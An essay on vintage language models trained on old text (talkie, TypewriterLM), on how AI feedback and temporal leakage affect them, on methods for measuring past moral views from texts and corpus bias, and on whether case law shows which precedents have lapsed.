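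Outsiders could check a suspicious answer more easily if they had access to the corpus. Luo and colleagues released theirs, so anyone can search it for the source of such an answer, as the team did with the Civil Rights Act. At the end of May 2026, talkie's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, listed three models and no public dataset. According to Willison, Levine has promised to do his best to share the data, or at least the scripts for rebuilding it.

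### Claude as talkie's teacher

A base model, which has only been through pretraining, simply continues text. It can finish a half-written letter, but it may respond to a question with five more questions. To make talkie conversational, Levine and colleagues needed examples of good answers. Existing datasets would have brought in modern knowledge and a modern idea of how a chatbot behaves, so the team made its own.

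The team started with old reference works that have a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and collections of fables. One was *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette*, from 1859. They turned passages into pairs of instructions and responses, and fine-tuned talkie on them. This was a good choice for moral data because etiquette manuals are full of small judgements about what people owe each other, such as how soon to call on a grieving neighbour.

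The team then used present-day AI to train talkie further. They generated new prompts, such as requests to summarise a document, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers. Preference optimisation then made talkie more likely to answer in the way that Claude rated higher. On prompts held back for testing, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, the team had Claude Opus 4.6 hold conversations with talkie and fine-tuned talkie on the better ones.

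Claude was only asked to rate how well talkie followed instructions, but its ratings could also have influenced talkie's morals. Suppose a user asks whether a widow should forgive the son who gambled away her savings. One of talkie's drafts says firmly that she should and quotes the parable of the prodigal son. Another lists some considerations on each side. If Claude finds the second more helpful, talkie becomes more likely to weigh considerations and less likely to give a verdict, and a user could mistake this for how people made moral judgments in 1930. The rise from 2.0 to 3.4 doesn't show whether such a shift took place, but Bhatia and colleagues found that fine-tuning can quickly change a model's stance on immigration, which is a good reason to test for one.

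There is clearer evidence of influence on style. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that AI feedback inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period, and after this training the smaller version wrote in "listicles", the numbered lists found in web articles. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models represent the past, found that all the models it tested showed some trace of a shared machine style. Talkie was only modestly good at matching the style of a given decade. Claude may not have caused either result. Models may share some habits regardless of their training data, and talkie's corpus probably contains more text from the later decades, which would make it sound too modern for the earlier ones.

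Willison likes what he calls "vegan" models, which learn only from licensed or out-of-copyright text. He thinks talkie's base model qualifies but that the chat model "isn't entirely pure". The same distinction applies to moral data, so the base model is the better choice for studying pre-1931 text through talkie, although it is awkward to question. The Polish project *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which trained models from scratch on pre-1918 text, had to design its tests for a base model that only continues text.

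Levine and colleagues hope that larger vintage models will eventually be able to judge answers themselves, which would remove Claude from the process. The models would then judge answers by the values in the old corpus, including those about wives and servants.

### TypewriterLM's stricter method

Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of post-training from the start. Their model, TypewriterLM, is smaller than talkie, with 7.24 billion parameters and 54 billion tokens of training text from 1700 to 1913. Their method, lexically grounded instruction tuning, restricts which words a sample answer may contain.

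Each answer comes from a passage in an old document. Every word of the answer must appear either in that passage or in a short list of function words such as "the", "this" and "thou". Any number in the answer must also appear in the passage. A program checks this and throws out answers that fail, with small allowances for word endings and OCR errors. For example, an answer based on a sermon about charity can't include "empathy" or "boundaries" unless that word appears in the sermon.

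The rule controls vocabulary but doesn't fully control meaning. For example, "The master must be kind and the servant obedient" could become "The master must be obedient and the servant kind" and still pass the check, because the words are the same. Luo and colleagues built their answers from the source text, so reversals like this should be rare, but a subtler change of emphasis could also pass.

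Modern AI also helped make TypewriterLM's question-and-answer pairs. A language model ranked the candidate answers for quality, and the team kept the best 1,000. Claude Opus then wrote a question for each answer, and people reviewed the questions for historical fit. For a larger set, the team trained TypewriterLM's own base model to write the questions, and a modern model filtered the results, leaving 287,860 pairs.

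The question paired with an old passage can change what a model learns from it. Suppose the passage says that a wife should defer to her husband about money. The model learns to recommend deference if the passage answers "How should a wife behave when bills arrive?", but to report it as a custom if the passage answers "What did people expect of wives?" Human review helps, and so does having a vintage model write the questions.

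The stricter method doesn't seem to reduce ability much. When Luo and colleagues compared TypewriterLM with GPT-1900, a smaller vintage model that learned from answers freely written by modern AI, TypewriterLM's two chat versions won 46.5% and 42.0% of the comparisons. The version trained on the larger set differed significantly from talkie on only one of four measures of following instructions, though the version trained on the small set did significantly worse on all four. Talkie was far better at recalling historical facts, but it is nearly twice the size and had almost five times as much text, so the gap can't be attributed to the method of post-training.

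### How clean the text has to be

Tests of foresight have the strictest need to exclude later text. Levine and colleagues mention a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A single misdated physics textbook could supply the answer and make the test worthless. A moral version would test whether a model trained on text up to 1913 can arrive at an argument against segregation of the kind that later won. TypewriterLM's leak about the Civil Rights Act would ruin that test. Telling a modern chatbot to pretend that it is 1913 is no substitute, because *Time Machine Experiments* points out that such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge.

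Other uses can tolerate more. The table gives a rough grading.

| Use | Later text by people | AI transcription | Modern AI in post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a model can anticipate a later idea | Ruins the test | Avoid | Avoid |
| Finding out what people of a period thought | Misleads unless dated | Check against the scan | Avoid |
| Comparing a chatbot's moral judgements with ones no AI has shaped | Harmless | Check the words that carry the judgement | Avoid |
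| Adding examples of care and practical reasoning to a general model | Harmless | Usually acceptable | Acceptable |
| Letting students talk to an imitation of 1930 | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable if they know about it |

The third of these uses requires independence from AI, but the exact year is unimportant, so a 1960 preface does no harm. Using an AI judge would seriously undermine it, because the comparison would then be partly between one chatbot and another. A developer who only wants more examples of patient nursing in a general model's training data can accept a few guessed words and would benefit from the cleaner text.

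The uses that need the cleanest text often need little enough of it for people to check by hand. Nobody can proofread 260 billion tokens, but a study of how Victorian advice columns answered grown children who wanted to leave home might need 2,000 letters. A few careful readers could compare each letter with its scan, look up the volume's real date and remove the editor's notes. They could then study the letters directly, without a vintage model and its faults.

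## Whose moral views do old texts record, and how far are they from today's?

Two thousand carefully checked letters to Victorian advice columns would show how the people who wrote to newspapers, and the editors who answered them, reasoned about grown children who wanted to leave home. Researchers would learn little from them about the views of mothers who couldn't write. Nobody polled the Victorians, so there is no independent record of general opinion to compare with the letters, and researchers have to estimate from surviving texts how far Victorian moral views were from today's.

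### Where the surveys begin

The most direct way to measure moral change is to ask people the same question for decades. George Gallup's organisation, which has polled Americans since 1935, asked in 1937 whether people would vote for a woman for president if she qualified "in every other respect". The wording implies that being a woman was a missing qualification. In 1937, 33% said yes, and in 2019, 94% did.

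Gallup's series on interracial marriage shows an even larger change. Approval was 4% in 1958, 20% in 1968, 48% in 1991 and 94% in 2021. The question's wording changed (the first version asked about "white and colored people"), but rewording could not plausibly account for a rise of 90 points. The Supreme Court struck down the last state bans in 1967, when about a fifth of the public approved of such marriages.

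Other views have hardly changed. Roughly nine in ten Americans still tell Gallup that it is wrong for a married person to have an affair, and a preacher of 1890 would have agreed. So a model trained on old texts could be close to current opinion on adultery but very far from it on who may marry whom.

Surveys can't settle the matter for public-domain text because they start too late. A corpus that stops at 1930 ends five years before Gallup's first poll. The early polls were also less representative than later ones. Gallup wanted to predict elections, so his interviewers looked for likely voters, which left out most Black Southerners. They also spoke to too few women.

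### The Moral Choice Machine

Researchers have tried to calculate the moral views of earlier periods from the texts themselves. *The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020) scored the same list of actions using books from as early as 1510 and news from as late as 2009.

Their method starts with a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns each sentence into a list of 512 numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings, treated as vectors, measures how alike they are, and it equals 1 when both point in the same direction.

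To score an action such as "kill people", the program puts it into ten question templates, including "Should I …?", "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?". Each question has a "yes" answer and a "no" answer, such as "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not". If *q* is the embedding of the question, *a* that of the "yes" answer and *b* that of the "no" answer, then

score = cos(*a*, *q*) − cos(*b*, *q*)

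If "Should I kill people?" has a similarity of 0.60 to the "yes" answer and 0.66 to the "no" answer, the score is 0.60 − 0.66 = −0.06, which counts as disapproval. The program then averages the scores from all ten templates.

To compare sources, Schramowski's team took an encoder already trained on modern English and trained it further on one collection at a time, partly by having it predict the sentences before and after a given one. The collections were digitised books from the British Library, Reuters news from three periods, and a mixture of scripture (the Bible, the Quran, and Buddhist and Mormon texts) and the constitutions of 193 countries. The table shows where some actions ranked in each collection, out of at least 125 actions, with 1 being the most approved.

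| Action | Books 1510–1699 | Books 1700–1799 | Books 1800–1899 | Scripture and constitutions | News 1987 | News 1996–97 | News 2008–09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love my parents | 18 | 13 | 44 | 35 | 22 | 83 | 70 |
| Become a good parent | 26 | 75 | 3 | 31 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Go to church | 110 | 73 | 57 | 11 | 94 | 19 | 27 |
| Divorce my wife | 47 | 28 | 123 | 96 | 123 | 115 | 125 |
| Steal money | 103 | 104 | 112 | 110 | 102 | 122 | 101 |
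| Kill people | 75 | 98 | 122 | 67 | 107 | 123 | 84 |
| Trust a machine | 97 | 121 | 13 | 118 | 73 | 86 | 56 |

Some of these rankings are believable. Stealing ranks low in all the texts, churchgoing ranks high in scripture, and loving one's parents ranks higher in the older books than in the later news. Schramowski and colleagues concluded that text contains accurate traces of a society's moral choices.

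Other results are hard to accept. Churchgoing ranks 110th in the oldest books, although for much of that period English law fined people who stayed away from church. Divorcing one's wife ranks 28th in 18th-century books, when a full divorce in England required a private Act of Parliament. In the books of 1510 to 1699, "torture my friend" has the third-highest score (0.116). In scripture and constitutions, "kill people" ranks 67th, above "be moral" at 121st.

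One cause is that the program scores every action, even if the source never mentions it. The word "divorce" doesn't occur in the 1987 news, a small set of about 107,000 sentences, yet divorcing one's wife ranks 123rd there. That rank can only come from the encoder's earlier training on modern text or from side effects of the further training. This is a form of temporal leakage in which the later material is in the measuring tool instead of the corpus. Schramowski's team marked such cases and left their effect to future work.

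The score also responds to pleasant words regardless of what the sentence means. Before any further training, the encoder scored "harm people" at −0.058 and "harm good people" at −0.035. Putting seven kind adjectives before "people" raised the score to +0.019, which counts as approval. The encoder also scored eating animal products (−0.061) lower than killing people (−0.047), though the paper concedes that rankings of unrelated actions are questionable.

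Schramowski and other co-authors dropped the paired answers in a follow-up on newer language models, *Large pre-trained language models contain human-like biases of what is right and wrong to do* (2022). They found a single direction in the embeddings of BERT, a 2018 Google model, that orders actions from wrong to right. This order agreed fairly well with people's ratings. The follow-up improves the tool, but it doesn't confirm any of the rankings for 1700 because both the model and the people were modern.

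### Following one word for two centuries

Another approach is to track how a single word is used over time. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) used word embeddings from Google Books, with a separate set for each decade from 1800 to 1999. A word's embedding depends on the words that appear near it in that decade's books.

Their reference points came from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which sorts words into virtues and vices under five headings, such as care and harm or fairness and cheating. They averaged the embeddings of the virtue words to get one point, **m**₊, and those of the vice words to get the other, **m**₋. The probability that a word with embedding **q** belongs to class *c* is proportional to exp(−‖**q** − **m**_c‖), so it falls as **q** gets farther from **m**_c.

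"Slavery" started near the border between virtue and vice in the early 1800s and moved steadily towards vice, with a drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War. "Democracy" moved the other way and became associated with fairness. The team tested the method by hiding one dictionary word at a time and predicting its class. For the 1990s, the method correctly classified words as virtue or vice 90% of the time. It chose the right one of ten finer categories 59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

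The method agrees less closely with people's judgments. Its moral scores had a correlation of 0.43 with people's ratings of how pleasant words are, but pleasantness is only a rough stand-in for morality, since a word like "dessert" is pleasant without being moral. Xie and colleagues also found a visible match with a 2013 Pew survey on subjects such as abortion, but it covered only eight topics and can't show how well the method works for earlier decades.

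The method can't easily separate a change in attitude from a change in meaning. "Gay" became morally charged in the results because it came to refer to homosexuality, whereas earlier it meant "lively". "Cheerfulness" and "candour" were among the ten nouns that moved most steeply towards vice, though readers probably didn't come to disapprove of cheerfulness. The position of "slavery" in 1800 could also mean either that most writers were indifferent or that the views of fierce opponents and defenders averaged out.

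*Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) checked its word associations against US census data. The more strongly an occupation's name was associated with words for women rather than men, the larger the share of women in that occupation tended to be. The paper also listed the adjectives most associated with Asian surnames. In the 1910s these included "barbaric" and "monstrous", and by the 1990s "inhibited" and "passive". The later words are less hostile but still a stereotype, so using text from 1990 instead of the 1910s would replace one prejudice with another.

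A later paper, *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change* (Ramezani, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), presents a method for finding which texts caused a change in moral tone toward a person or group. The method sorts the articles that mention the person or group into topics. When the tone shifts, the method removes each topic in turn and measures how far the tone returns to its earlier level. The topic whose removal brings the tone closest to that level is the likely source. One of the paper's cases is *New York Times* coverage of Bill Clinton from December 1997 to March 1998, when the Lewinsky scandal broke.

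They tested whether tone depends on topic using tweets that people had labelled by hand. The model's correlation with human judgements of positive or negative tone was 0.81 when it used the topic and 0.64 when it didn't. A version built on BERT, which reads words in context, reached 0.76 without the topic. For judgements about harm, the topic-based version's correlation was only 0.06, no better than chance. Ramezani and colleagues' data go back only to 1987. If someone could apply the method to two centuries of books, it might show whether abolitionist tracts, war reports or later histories changed the tone of the word "slavery".

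A researcher starting today could instead have a large language model read each document in full and record what position the author takes and why, which would avoid the mistake about "gay". This would bring a present-day AI system's idea of morality into the measurement, so people would need to check a sample of its readings against the originals. The researcher could also put the questions to a vintage model.

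### Violence at the Old Bailey

Court transcripts allow a measure that doesn't depend on a list of virtues. Klingenstein, Hitchcock and DeDeo (2014), in *The civilizing process in London's Old Bailey*, studied the spoken testimony in trials from 1760 to 1913. They grouped words into sets of synonyms, classed each trial as violent or nonviolent by its charge, and measured how well the words distinguished the two kinds of trial. If every word were equally common in both kinds, a word picked at random would give no clue to which kind of trial it came from.

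In the late 18th century, what was said in court gave almost no clue to whether a trial was for a violent crime. From around 1800 the two kinds of trial became more different. DeDeo's *When Theft Was Worse Than Murder* (Nautilus, 2014) describes what this looked like in court. Around 1780 a witness in a theft trial might mention in passing that someone had beaten or even stabbed the victim. By the early 20th century such details came up mostly in trials for assault and murder. The change continued at a nearly constant rate for 150 years, and DeDeo thinks no single reformer or book could have produced it.

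He interprets it partly as falling tolerance of violence and partly as the state's growing concern with enforcing the new standard. The numbers alone aren't enough to separate a change in attitudes from a change in how the court worked. Defence lawyers were still fairly new in 1760, and the conviction rate rose from about 60% in 1800 to about 80% a century later. Mackenzie, Sainudin and colleagues, in *A nonparametric view of the civilizing process in London's Old Bailey*, warn that statisticians may overlook how far such records depend on historical circumstances. Without suitable methods, they argue, researchers can use the analysis to raise questions but not to support strong claims.

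The Old Bailey result points to a moral view that a filter for offensive statements would miss, because no sentence in the transcript states it. Nobody in the theft trial says that stabbing is acceptable. The clerk records the stabbing between the description of a silver spoon and its price, and the court moves on. A model trained on thousands of such pages learns to expect no reaction to the stabbing.

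### One copy of each book

All these measures rely on a collection of texts to represent a society. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) showed in *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* that Google Books does not, because it resembles a library with one copy of each book. A sermon that sold 50,000 copies counts the same as one that sold only a few, unless the popular one went through new editions that libraries also kept.

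A single prolific author can distort the record. Upton Sinclair published 11 novels about a character named Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953. In the fiction part of Google Books, "Lanny" appears more often than "Hitler" during most of the Second World War.

The mix of books also changes over time, with scientific and medical works making up a growing share of the collection during the 20th century. Since the 1960s, "Figure", capitalized as in a caption, has been more common than "figure". Even the first version of the fiction set contained a lot of medical writing. Pechenick and colleagues concluded that only the second version of the fiction set largely avoids the problem, and that most existing claims about cultural change from Google Books are open to question.

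This matters for the "slavery" and "democracy" results because Xie's team drew their two-century curves from the full English collection rather than the fiction set. A word's curve can shift because the collection comes to include fewer novels and more economics. The drop for "slavery" in the 1860s is more reliable than the later part of the curve, since it came before most of the growth in scientific publishing.

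Researchers have two partial remedies. The first is to use a balanced corpus, such as the Corpus of Historical American English, which keeps the mix of genres steady from decade to decade. *Diachronic semantic change in language is constrained by how people use and learn language* points out that this can hide real changes in what the public chose to read. The corpus is also tiny, with 400 million words compared with about half a trillion in the English part of Google's 2012 data. The second is to repeat the analysis on a different kind of source. *The rise and fall of rationality in language*, which tracks words for reasoning and intuition in books, found the same trends in the *New York Times*. But agreement between two printed sources can't reveal a bias they share.

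### The newspapers that someone scanned

Newspapers reached more people than most books, but only some newspapers are online. Hanlon and Beach caution in *Historical Newspaper Data* that even the largest databases are a selected sample. To find out how the sample differs from the whole, a researcher needs a list of the newspapers that once existed.

Publishers in Victorian Britain issued yearly press directories for advertisers, listing each paper's town, price and political leaning. *Contextualizing Victorian Newspapers* (2020) describes how a team digitised these directories and linked the entries to papers in the British Newspaper Archive. In *Bias and representativeness in digitized newspaper collections*, Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) compared a widely used set of provincial papers with the directories, a procedure they called an environmental scan. It can show, for example,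 that a collection has too few cheap papers or too many from one party.

Suppose a port town had three newspapers in 1889. The merchants read a Conservative daily, the chapel-goers a Liberal weekly, and the dockers a halfpenny paper that ran for four years. The town library bound the first two and threw the third away. When the dockers went on strike, the daily wrote about broken contracts and the weekly about hungry children and drink. Only the halfpenny paper printed the strikers' own view of what a fair employer owed them. A scan of the library's shelves would miss that view, though the press directory would at least show that the third paper had existed.

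A developer who knows which newspapers are missing from a corpus can avoid describing it as "what people thought in 1889" and can see where more scanning would help most. Chronicling America already includes Black newspapers, several of which announced the launch in 1910 of *The Crisis*, the magazine that W. E. B. Du Bois edited for the civil rights organisation NAACP. But if a developer gives every page equal weight, these newspapers will have little influence among some 20 million pages.

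### Who could write

Schooling limited who could write texts before libraries selected which ones to keep. In England in 1841, about a third of grooms and almost half of brides signed the marriage register with a mark because they couldn't write their names. In the US census of 1870, about 80% of Black people aged 14 and over were illiterate, against about 12% of white people. Many Southern states had made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read.

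Someone who could write still needed a publisher or the money to print a book. Then a library had to acquire the book, and the paper had to last. Each of these steps favoured men, the well-off and the respectable. Archives hold many household manuals written for servants but few written by them.

The Old Bailey records partly avoid this problem. DeDeo estimates that the cases he studied involved about a million people, including witnesses and defendants who left no other words behind. But witnesses answered only the questions the court put to them. A maid could explain where she had been on Tuesday night, but nobody asked her whether it was right to hang a person for stealing lace.

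### Dissent in print and in the drawer

Printed text therefore records the views of the minority who could publish, and what most of them said can differ from what most people believed. It also includes dissenters, some of whom argued for views that are now standard. The number of dissenters in a corpus depends on how much they risked by speaking out.

In about 1785, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay on sex between men, which English law then punished with death. He examined one by one the usual charges that it weakened the men who did it, reduced the population, and deprived women of husbands. He found no harm that could justify the penalty, and attributed its severity to disgust. He never published the essay, which the literary scholar Louis Crompton brought out in 1978.

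A corpus that selects books by publication date will place Bentham's argument in 1978 rather than the 18th century. A developer who selects by date of writing instead might face a copyright problem, because the American rule that protects long-unpublished letters may cover the essay until the end of 2047. So the public-domain text of 1785 looks more unanimous than educated opinion was. We can't tell by how much, since others who thought the same may have burned their notes or never written any.

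Little of what enslaved people in the United States thought about slavery reached print. The 1860 census counted nearly four million enslaved people, but only about a hundred book-length narratives by people who had been enslaved appeared before the end of the Civil War, including Frederick Douglass's in 1845. Slaveholders and their ministers left sermons, treatises, plantation letters and account books. When a text-based measure places "slavery" between virtue and vice in the early 1800s, it averages the views of people who were almost all free.

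Some of this testimony was also published in a form that made it easy to dismiss. Harriet Jacobs published *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* in 1861 under a pseudonym, with a white editor. Many historians took it for a novel until Jean Fagan Yellin documented Jacobs's authorship in the 1980s. A classifier that relies on old catalogue entries could still label the book as fiction.

Between 1936 and 1938, the Federal Writers' Project, a government jobs programme for writers, collected the largest body of testimony from people born into slavery. The Library of Congress has more than 2,300 of these accounts online, and they are free to use. Although they describe the 1850s, a strict 1930 cutoff excludes them from a vintage model's training data. They also need careful reading, because most of the interviewers were white, and an old man in segregated Mississippi had good reason to speak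 mildly about the family that had owned him, especially if its grandchildren lived nearby.

### What becomes of a 2% view

The importance of rare dissent depends on what someone asks of the model. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents about whether a wife may leave a husband who beats her. In 9,800, the author says she must stay, and in the other 200, or 2%, the author says she may leave.

If "stay" counts as −1 and "go" as +1, the corpus's average score is (200 − 9,800) / 10,000 = −0.96. If the number of dissenters doubled, the average would rise only to −0.92, so a chart of moral change based on it would look almost flat while the argument was gaining ground.

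A model that learned these proportions exactly would complete the sentence "A wife whose husband beats her should" with "stay" at a probability of 0.98 and "go" at 0.02, so about two answers in 100 would be the dissenting one. But developers often set a model to favour more likely words, which makes its output more uniform than the documents were. A common setting, a temperature of 0.5, squares each probability and rescales the results. The chance of the dissenting answer becomes 0.02² / (0.98² + 0.02²), or about 1 in 2,400. If the model always picks the most likely word, that answer never appears.

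The result is very different if someone asks for the best argument that she may go, because the request points the model towards documents that contain that argument. If 190 of the 200 dissenters argue it in full, and 98 of the other authors state it in order to rebut it, then 190 of the 288 statements, or 66%, come from people who believed it. At 2,000 words each, those 190 dissenters supply 380,000 words of argument, and the thousands of documents that never mention it barely affect the answer.

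This doesn't guarantee a good argument, because a base model tends to produce a typical answer to such a request, and the strongest of the 190 essays may be unusual. Somebody, preferably a person rather than a chatbot, has to compare several drafts and choose.

It also matters that the dissenters published. If all 200 had left their essays unpublished, as Bentham did, the 98 rebuttals would be the only source, and the model would learn the argument only in its opponents' words. In Bentham's case, the model might still have the materials to reconstruct it. His *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, published in 1789, holds that punishment is groundless where there is no mischief to prevent. A model trained on that book and on the criminal law of the time would have the general principle and the case to apply it to. Someone could test whether a vintage model would put the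 two together, provided that its corpus did not include the 1978 edition of Bentham's essay.

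## Do legal and religious texts show which of their rules have lapsed?

The law that Bentham attacked in his unpublished essay has since changed, and the dates are on public record. In 1861 Parliament replaced the death penalty for sex between men with imprisonment, and in 1967 it legalised such sex in private in England and Wales for men aged 21 or over. Nobody repealed a household manual's advice that a wife should obey, and the manual's text is the same today as it was in 1900.

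If legal texts reliably showed which rules had lapsed, a training pipeline (the programs that collect, filter and label text before a model learns from it) could use that information without asking a chatbot which values are out of date. Scripture also sets rules for how people live, but religious communities seldom withdraw a verse and usually reinterpret what it requires instead.

### How lawyers learn that a rule has lapsed

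Legislatures repeal or amend statutes, and courts overrule earlier decisions, declaring that judges should no longer follow them as precedent. The old text stays in print, so lawyers rely on citators, indexes that list the later cases citing a decision and record how those cases treated it. In 1873 Frank Shepard began printing these lists on gummed paper that lawyers could paste beside the decision. Modern commercial citators mark cases with coloured flags. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) warns that a lawyer who builds an argument on a lapsed case may lose and face professional consequences.

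All these signs appear after the rule, usually in a different document. A volume of decisions from 1896 can't contain later signs that its own rules have lapsed, and the developers of a vintage model have to leave out any that postdate the cutoff. A developer who wants them must either include later text or add labels from outside the corpus.

### *Plessy* and *Brown*

In 1890 Louisiana required railways to carry Black and white passengers in separate cars. A citizens' group in New Orleans chose Homer Plessy to test the law, and a detective arrested him in a car for white passengers in 1892. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to one. Justice Henry Billings Brown wrote that a legislature could take account of the people's customs and traditions. He added that if Black people saw separation as a badge of inferiority, that was only because they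 chose to see it that way.

In a case-law corpus that ends in 1930, *Plessy v. Ferguson* is valid law, and later decisions strengthen it. In *Gong Lum v. Rice* (1927), a unanimous Supreme Court cited *Plessy* when it let Mississippi keep Martha Lum, a Chinese American girl, out of a white school. A program that judged precedents by their later citations would correctly rate *Plessy* as well settled as of 1930.

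The same corpus contains Justice John Marshall Harlan's dissent from *Plessy*. He wrote that everyone knew the law's purpose was to keep Black people out of white cars, and that "our Constitution is color-blind". He predicted that the ruling would prove as harmful as *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, the 1857 decision that Black Americans could not be citizens. But a dissent has no legal force, and nothing in the corpus shows that Harlan's side later won.

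Harlan's own views were also outdated. He expected the white race to remain dominant for all time, and he described the Chinese as so different that the United States did not let them become citizens. He complained in part that a Chinese passenger could ride in a car closed to Black citizens. A developer who discarded the majority opinion but kept the dissent would still be keeping a superseded value.

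The Caselaw Access Project runs to 2020, so it also includes *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which a unanimous Court held that separate public schools are inherently unequal. But the opinion does not clearly show that *Plessy* had lapsed. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that any contrary language in *Plessy* "is rejected", but he never wrote that the Court was overruling the case, and he limited the holding to public education. In 1956 the Court ended segregation on the buses of Montgomery, Alabama, in *Gayle v. Browder*. That case was much closer to *Plessy*, which concerned a railway car, but the justices only affirmed the lower court in one sentence, citing three cases but not *Plessy*.

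A program that searched for "overruled" near "*Plessy*" would miss both decisions. It would be more likely to find later ones, such as *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), in which the justices wrote that *Plessy* "was wrong the day it was decided". So a program can easily overlook the decisions that changed the law, but a corpus that runs to the present also includes many later opinions in which judges describe that change.

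*Casey* also shows that the Court can overrule a case without a prior change in moral opinion. *Casey* reaffirmed a constitutional right to abortion, and the Court overruled it in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), a decision most Americans disapproved of in polls. A pipeline that treated every overruled case as a superseded value would put *Casey* in the same class as *Plessy*.

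Laws can mislead readers in the opposite way, by staying in the text after they have lost all force. Alabama's constitution kept its ban on interracial marriage until voters removed it in 2000, though courts had been unable to enforce it since the Supreme Court struck down such bans 33 years earlier.

### The slave cases

Judges still cite some precedents that arose under slavery, though the law has abolished it. Justin Simard's *Citing Slavery* (2020) studies what he calls slave cases, disputes in which enslaved people were parties or, far more often, the property at issue. Appeal court reports from the 15 slave states contain almost 11,000 of them. Simard found hundreds of opinions from the previous three decades that cited such cases on contracts, wills, evidence and other subjects. In 1994 the Supreme Court of Mississippi relied on a case about inheriting enslaved people to show that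 a contract to leave property by will is valid.

Simard argues that the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865, may have cancelled many of these precedents. The main legal databases, Westlaw and LexisNexis, did not flag them as doubtful. In 80% of the modern cases that relied on one, the judge did not mention slavery. By early 2025, the Citing Slavery Project, which Simard directs, had counted more than 7,000 direct citations, as Corey Williams reported for the Associated Press.

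One of these citations shows how easily updated wording can hide a text's origin. In 2004 the Supreme Court of North Carolina quoted *Armfield v. Moore*, an 1852 case, on a principle that underlies all fair dealing "between man and man". The judges replaced the last words with "[persons]". Ziff (2023) points out in *Citation, Slavery, and the Law as Choice* that they didn't mention that *Armfield* was a dispute over who owned a woman. A model trained on the 2004 opinion would learn an inclusive sentence about fairness without learning that it came from a slavery case.

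Simard (2023), in *The Precedential Weight of Slavery*, estimated that 18% of published American decisions are slave cases or lie within two citations of one. He started from a random sample of 200 slave cases and used citation data from the Caselaw Access Project. The figure probably overstates the influence of slave cases, because a judge may cite one for a point unrelated to slavery. He also found that courts cite slave cases about as often as other southern cases of the same period, so a similar number of disputes over land or cattle might lie within two citations of just as many decisions.

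In 1848 Maryland's highest court struck down a will in which John Townshend freed the people he enslaved. His relatives had argued that he was under an "insane delusion" because he believed God would punish him if he did not free them. American courts still use the insane delusion rule to set aside wills, and few judges mention its origin. Although the rule no longer keeps anyone enslaved, it still lets a court treat a person's conscience as a delusion when following it leaves his relatives with less money.

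Simard's 2020 article led *The Bluebook*, the standard guide to American legal citation, to add Rule 10.7.1(d) in 2021. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Bluebook Revises Rule for Citing Cases Involving Enslaved Persons* (2021) describes such changes between editions as rare. The rule requires writers who cite a slave case to add "(enslaved party)" or "(enslaved person at issue)", though Ziff explains that it binds only academic writing, not court filings. He wants courts to adopt it, partly because a lawyer who has to check whether a case involves slavery may decide to cite something else.

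The law professors Will Baude and Stephen Sachs objected to the rule on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy. They argued that many slave cases state ordinary rules that happened to arise in disputes over enslaved people, and that lawyers disagree about whether a morally repulsive case carries less legal weight, which a citation guide can't settle. They also noted that slavery shaped some cases in which no enslaved person was directly at issue, such as *Gibbons v. Ogden*, an 1824 dispute about steamboats. In a training pipeline, the label would therefore show what kind of dispute a rule arose in, but not whether slavery had shaped the rule.

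### Can language models find the signs?

A developer without access to a commercial citator might ask a language model to find the overruled cases. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested five models on 236 pairs of overruling and overruled Supreme Court cases. The pairs came from a list in the Constitution Annotated, an official commentary on the US Constitution, which includes only cases that a majority of the Court explicitly said it was overruling. Each model received the full text of the later decision and had to name the case or cases it overruled. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was fully correct for 73% of the pairs and OpenAI's GPT-5 for 71%.

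The models often failed at an easier version too. When the question named both cases and the right answer was always yes, GPT-5 was correct 75% of the time and wrongly answered no for 55 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct only 42% of the time, mostly because it answered "unknown" for 131 pairs. Both models always rejected the idea that an earlier case had overruled a later one, so they could follow the dates but often failed to recognize that a later case had overruled an earlier one.

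GPT-5 named the right cases for 82% of overrulings since 1954 but only 35% of those before 1882. The second figure is very rough because it rests on 17 pairs of cases. These dates are when the overruling decisions were made, so the weakness matters less for an old rule that judges abandoned recently, in modern English. Both models are over a year old, and newer ones may well do better. But Zhang and colleagues used only explicit overrulings, and less explicit decisions like *Brown* are harder.

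Labels that a language model produces also need checking. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) used language models to turn summaries of 3,299 Supreme Court cases into plain claims about the law and mark those that rested on an overruled case. Human checkers accepted 44 of 59 "overruled" claims (75%), compared with 92% of the claims marked as supported. The checkers also screened for clarity, so some rejected claims may have been unclear rather than mislabeled. Letting GPT-4o search the open web made its answers worse, because the search often returned loosely relevant cases.

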